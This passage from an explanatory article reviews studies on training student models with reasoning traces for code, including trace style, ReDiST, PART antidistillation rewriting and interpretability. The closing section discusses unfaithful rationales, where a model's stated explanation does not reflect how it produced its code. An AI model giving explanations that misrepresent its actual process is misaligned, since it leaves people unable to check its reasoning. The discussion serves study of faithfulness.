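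One student trained on the original examples. For another, Wang kept the same tasks and answers but replaced the reasoning with new traces. A separate model wrote these after seeing the task and Fable 5's answer, in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wang then tested both students at five points during training:

| Training step | HumanEval+, Fable 5's reasoning | HumanEval+, Qwen-style reasoning | MBPP+, Fable 5's reasoning | MBPP+, Qwen-style reasoning |
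|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.44% | 58.54% | 42.86% | 53.44% |
| 600 | 66.46% | 56.10% | 52.12% | 56.35% |
| 900 | 61.59% | 66.46% | 57.41% | 59.52% |
| 1,200 | 33.54% | 67.07% | 43.65% | 58.20% |
| 1,600 (final) | 64.63% | 68.29% | 52.38% | 59.52% |

At the end of training, the student that learned from Qwen-style traces led by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style.

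The size of this advantage is very uncertain. Wang trained each student only once, and the final lead on HumanEval+ is six problems. The score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning halved between steps 600 and 1,200 and then recovered, so the comparison depends heavily on when training stops. Wang repeated the test at step 1,200 and got the same result. If each student is judged at its best point, the lead shrinks to about two points on both benchmarks. The paper has a single author and links to a service that supplies such reasoning traces, which makes independent replication more important.

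It is also unclear whether style caused the difference, since the paper acknowledges that the two sets of traces differ in other ways. One possible difference is completeness. Wang writes that no provider releases its models' real reasoning traces, yet treats the reasoning in the Fable 5 data as the model's own. If that text was a summary, one student learned from full traces and the other from shortened ones.

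Two more comparisons in the paper help separate the effect of the trace from that of the answer. A student trained on traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, a strong model in the student's own family, scored only 46.95% on HumanEval+ and 24.60% on MBPP+. Those traces were by definition in the family's style, so a familiar style is not enough. Wang also collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and used two different methods to write traces for them. With Qwen-style traces, the student reached 59.15% and 60.05%. With traces that used a generic voice and numbered steps, it reached 3.66% and 6.61% and often got stuck repeating itself, so an unsuitable trace can evidently severely hurt a student's performance even when the answers are good.

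None of Wang's students trained on answers without traces, so the experiment can't show how much any of the traces helped. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) define a trace's value to a student in terms of exactly this comparison:

$$\text{utility} = M(\text{student trained on traces and answers}) - M(\text{same student trained on answers alone})$$

Here *M* is the score on a chosen benchmark. The same traces can be valuable on one benchmark and harmful on another, and their value also depends on the student.

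Their method, ReDiST, starts from the student's own attempts at a question. Another model revises the attempts that reached the right answer and repairs those that did not, using the documents supplied with the question. An untrained copy of the student then reads each version. A version passes if the copy gives the right answer after reading it, and the method keeps the passing version that makes the right answer most probable. The researchers tested ReDiST on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and not on code. Qwen3-8B trained on one benchmark, MuSiQue, and they also tested it on another, 2WikiMultiHopQA:

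| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| ReDiST | 58.4% | 68.6% |

The student learned less about MuSiQue from its own unedited attempts than from answers alone, even though they were in the style most familiar to it. The attempts became much more useful after another model corrected and clarified them. The benefit was also far larger on the benchmark the student had not trained on. With answers alone, the student seems to have learned to do well on MuSiQue but did somewhat worse elsewhere, while it seems to have learned something more general from the edited traces. Some of ReDiST's advantage may have come from other changes to training, such as giving extra weight to the final answer.

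Both studies suggest that a good training trace needs sound content in a form the student can use. For code, the evidence that familiarity matters still rests on Wang's single runs.

### Why developers hide traces, and what rewriting does

Traces make such good training data that developers have a commercial reason to keep them private. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) write in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that tens of thousands of traces can be enough to teach a student to reason about as well as its teacher. Companies therefore often withhold their commercial models' traces or show only a short summary. Wang says companies cite safety and intellectual property, but believes their real aim is to keep competitors out.

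Summaries also deprive users of information that could help them follow and check the model's work. Ding and colleagues looked for a way to show users nearly everything while making the text less useful for training. Their method, PART, rewrites a trace in two ways. It removes "self-talk", such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and it moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it. A passage about the list function might originally read:

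> Hmm, let me sort [5, 5, 3]. That gives [3, 5, 5], so the second item from the end is 5. Wait, that is the largest value again. So I need to remove duplicates first.

After rewriting, it might read:

> The function needs to remove duplicates first. Sorting [5, 5, 3] gives [3, 5, 5], and the second item from the end is 5, which is the largest value again.

A person learns the same thing from both. In a small survey, most participants found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But students that trained on them did much worse on LiveCodeBench:

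| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 62.4% |

These students trained on a collection of about 17,000 traces. A larger collection did not make up for the rewriting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.9% after training on 114,000 rewritten traces, below the 34.9% it scored with about 17,000 original ones.

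Ding and colleagues explain the effect of removing self-talk by how much each token changes the student. When the student predicts the next token, the size of the training signal, measured by the squared length of the gradient, is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the student gives to token *i*, and *y* is the token the teacher actually wrote. If there were only two possible tokens and the student gave the right one a probability of 0.9, the result would be 0.02. With a probability of 0.2, it would be 1.28, or 64 times as much. Students tend to give words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" low probabilities, so these words have a large influence on training even though they say little about the problem.

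Moving the conclusions may matter more. A student that learns from rewritten traces has to state each conclusion before working it out, so its written steps can no longer help it get there. The main results combine both changes, so the effect of each is unknown. But in the mathematics experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, removing words such as "wait" lowered scores by only about three points.

PART's effect on LiveCodeBench is the best evidence from code that students don't simply absorb the information in a trace, because the rewriting preserved nearly all of that information. Knowledge of code can't explain the effect either, since the rewriting left the final programs unchanged. The result is consistent with students learning habits, but also with students learning steps, provided the steps come in an order that lets each one build on the last.

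This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that students do better when the code comes before the rationale. The difference probably depends on whether the student has to write out intermediate results before it can find an algorithm. If it can write the program directly, it loses little by explaining it afterwards.

Ding's and Wang's explanations are also hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues argue that unfamiliar words are valuable in the training signal, while Wang argues that familiar reasoning teaches better. Both could be right about their own students. The older Qwen2.5 models may have had little earlier training on reasoning traces, so "Wait" could have introduced a new habit. A newer model such as Qwen3.5-9B-Base may already have the habit and gain more from traces that use it in the usual way. Comparing older and newer students trained on the same traces would help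 settle the question.

Traces that teach well can be hard for people to read. Bhambri and colleagues trained students with about eight billion parameters on four kinds of text: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of them written afterwards, and the researchers' own short rule-based traces. They also had 100 people rate the texts, 25 for each kind. R1's traces produced the most accurate students but were rated the least interpretable, averaging 3.39 out of 5, and the mental effort they required was rated 4.59 out of 5 on average. The researchers recommend treating training data and explanations for users as separate problems. However, a user who sees only a friendlier explanation has even less evidence for judging how the model reached its answer.

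### Can an unfaithful rationale be a good training target?

A student can learn well from a rationale that misrepresents how the teacher reached its answer. The clearest example in code is the Qwen-style traces in *TraceForge*. The model that wrote them had Fable 5's answers but not the reasoning behind them, so the traces could not have been faithful reports of that reasoning. The student trained on them still did at least as well as the one trained on the reasoning in the original data.

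A student can learn faithful reasoning from unfaithful explanations, because faithfulness concerns the relation between a text and the model that wrote it. Suppose a teacher has memorized the solution to the list function, writes `set(xs)`, and then generates a sensible explanation about duplicates. The explanation is unfaithful to how the teacher produced the code. But a student that hasn't memorized the solution could learn from many such examples to look for duplicates first, and then write code that depends on what it found. The student's rationale would then be faithful. Conversely, a student could copy the style of a perfectly faithful teacher while producing its own answers from memory.

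For teaching, a rationale should give the student a usable way to reach the code, even if the teacher reached it differently. The lookup-table version of the list function fails this condition because its code doesn't follow the rationale, but it would still pass a filter that ran only the two visible tests. A student that saw many examples like it would learn to write a reasonable explanation followed by code that doesn't use it.

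Scores alone might not reveal the problem. The students trained on swapped maze traces found the right paths, and Llama-3.2-1B named the right museum after citing the wrong job. Such a student may be good enough for a developer who only wants working programs. But if people need to be able to check the student's reasoning, the developer has to test the student itself, for example by changing a step in its trace and seeing whether the program changes too. Testing the teacher isn't enough, because the student may use the same words in a different way.
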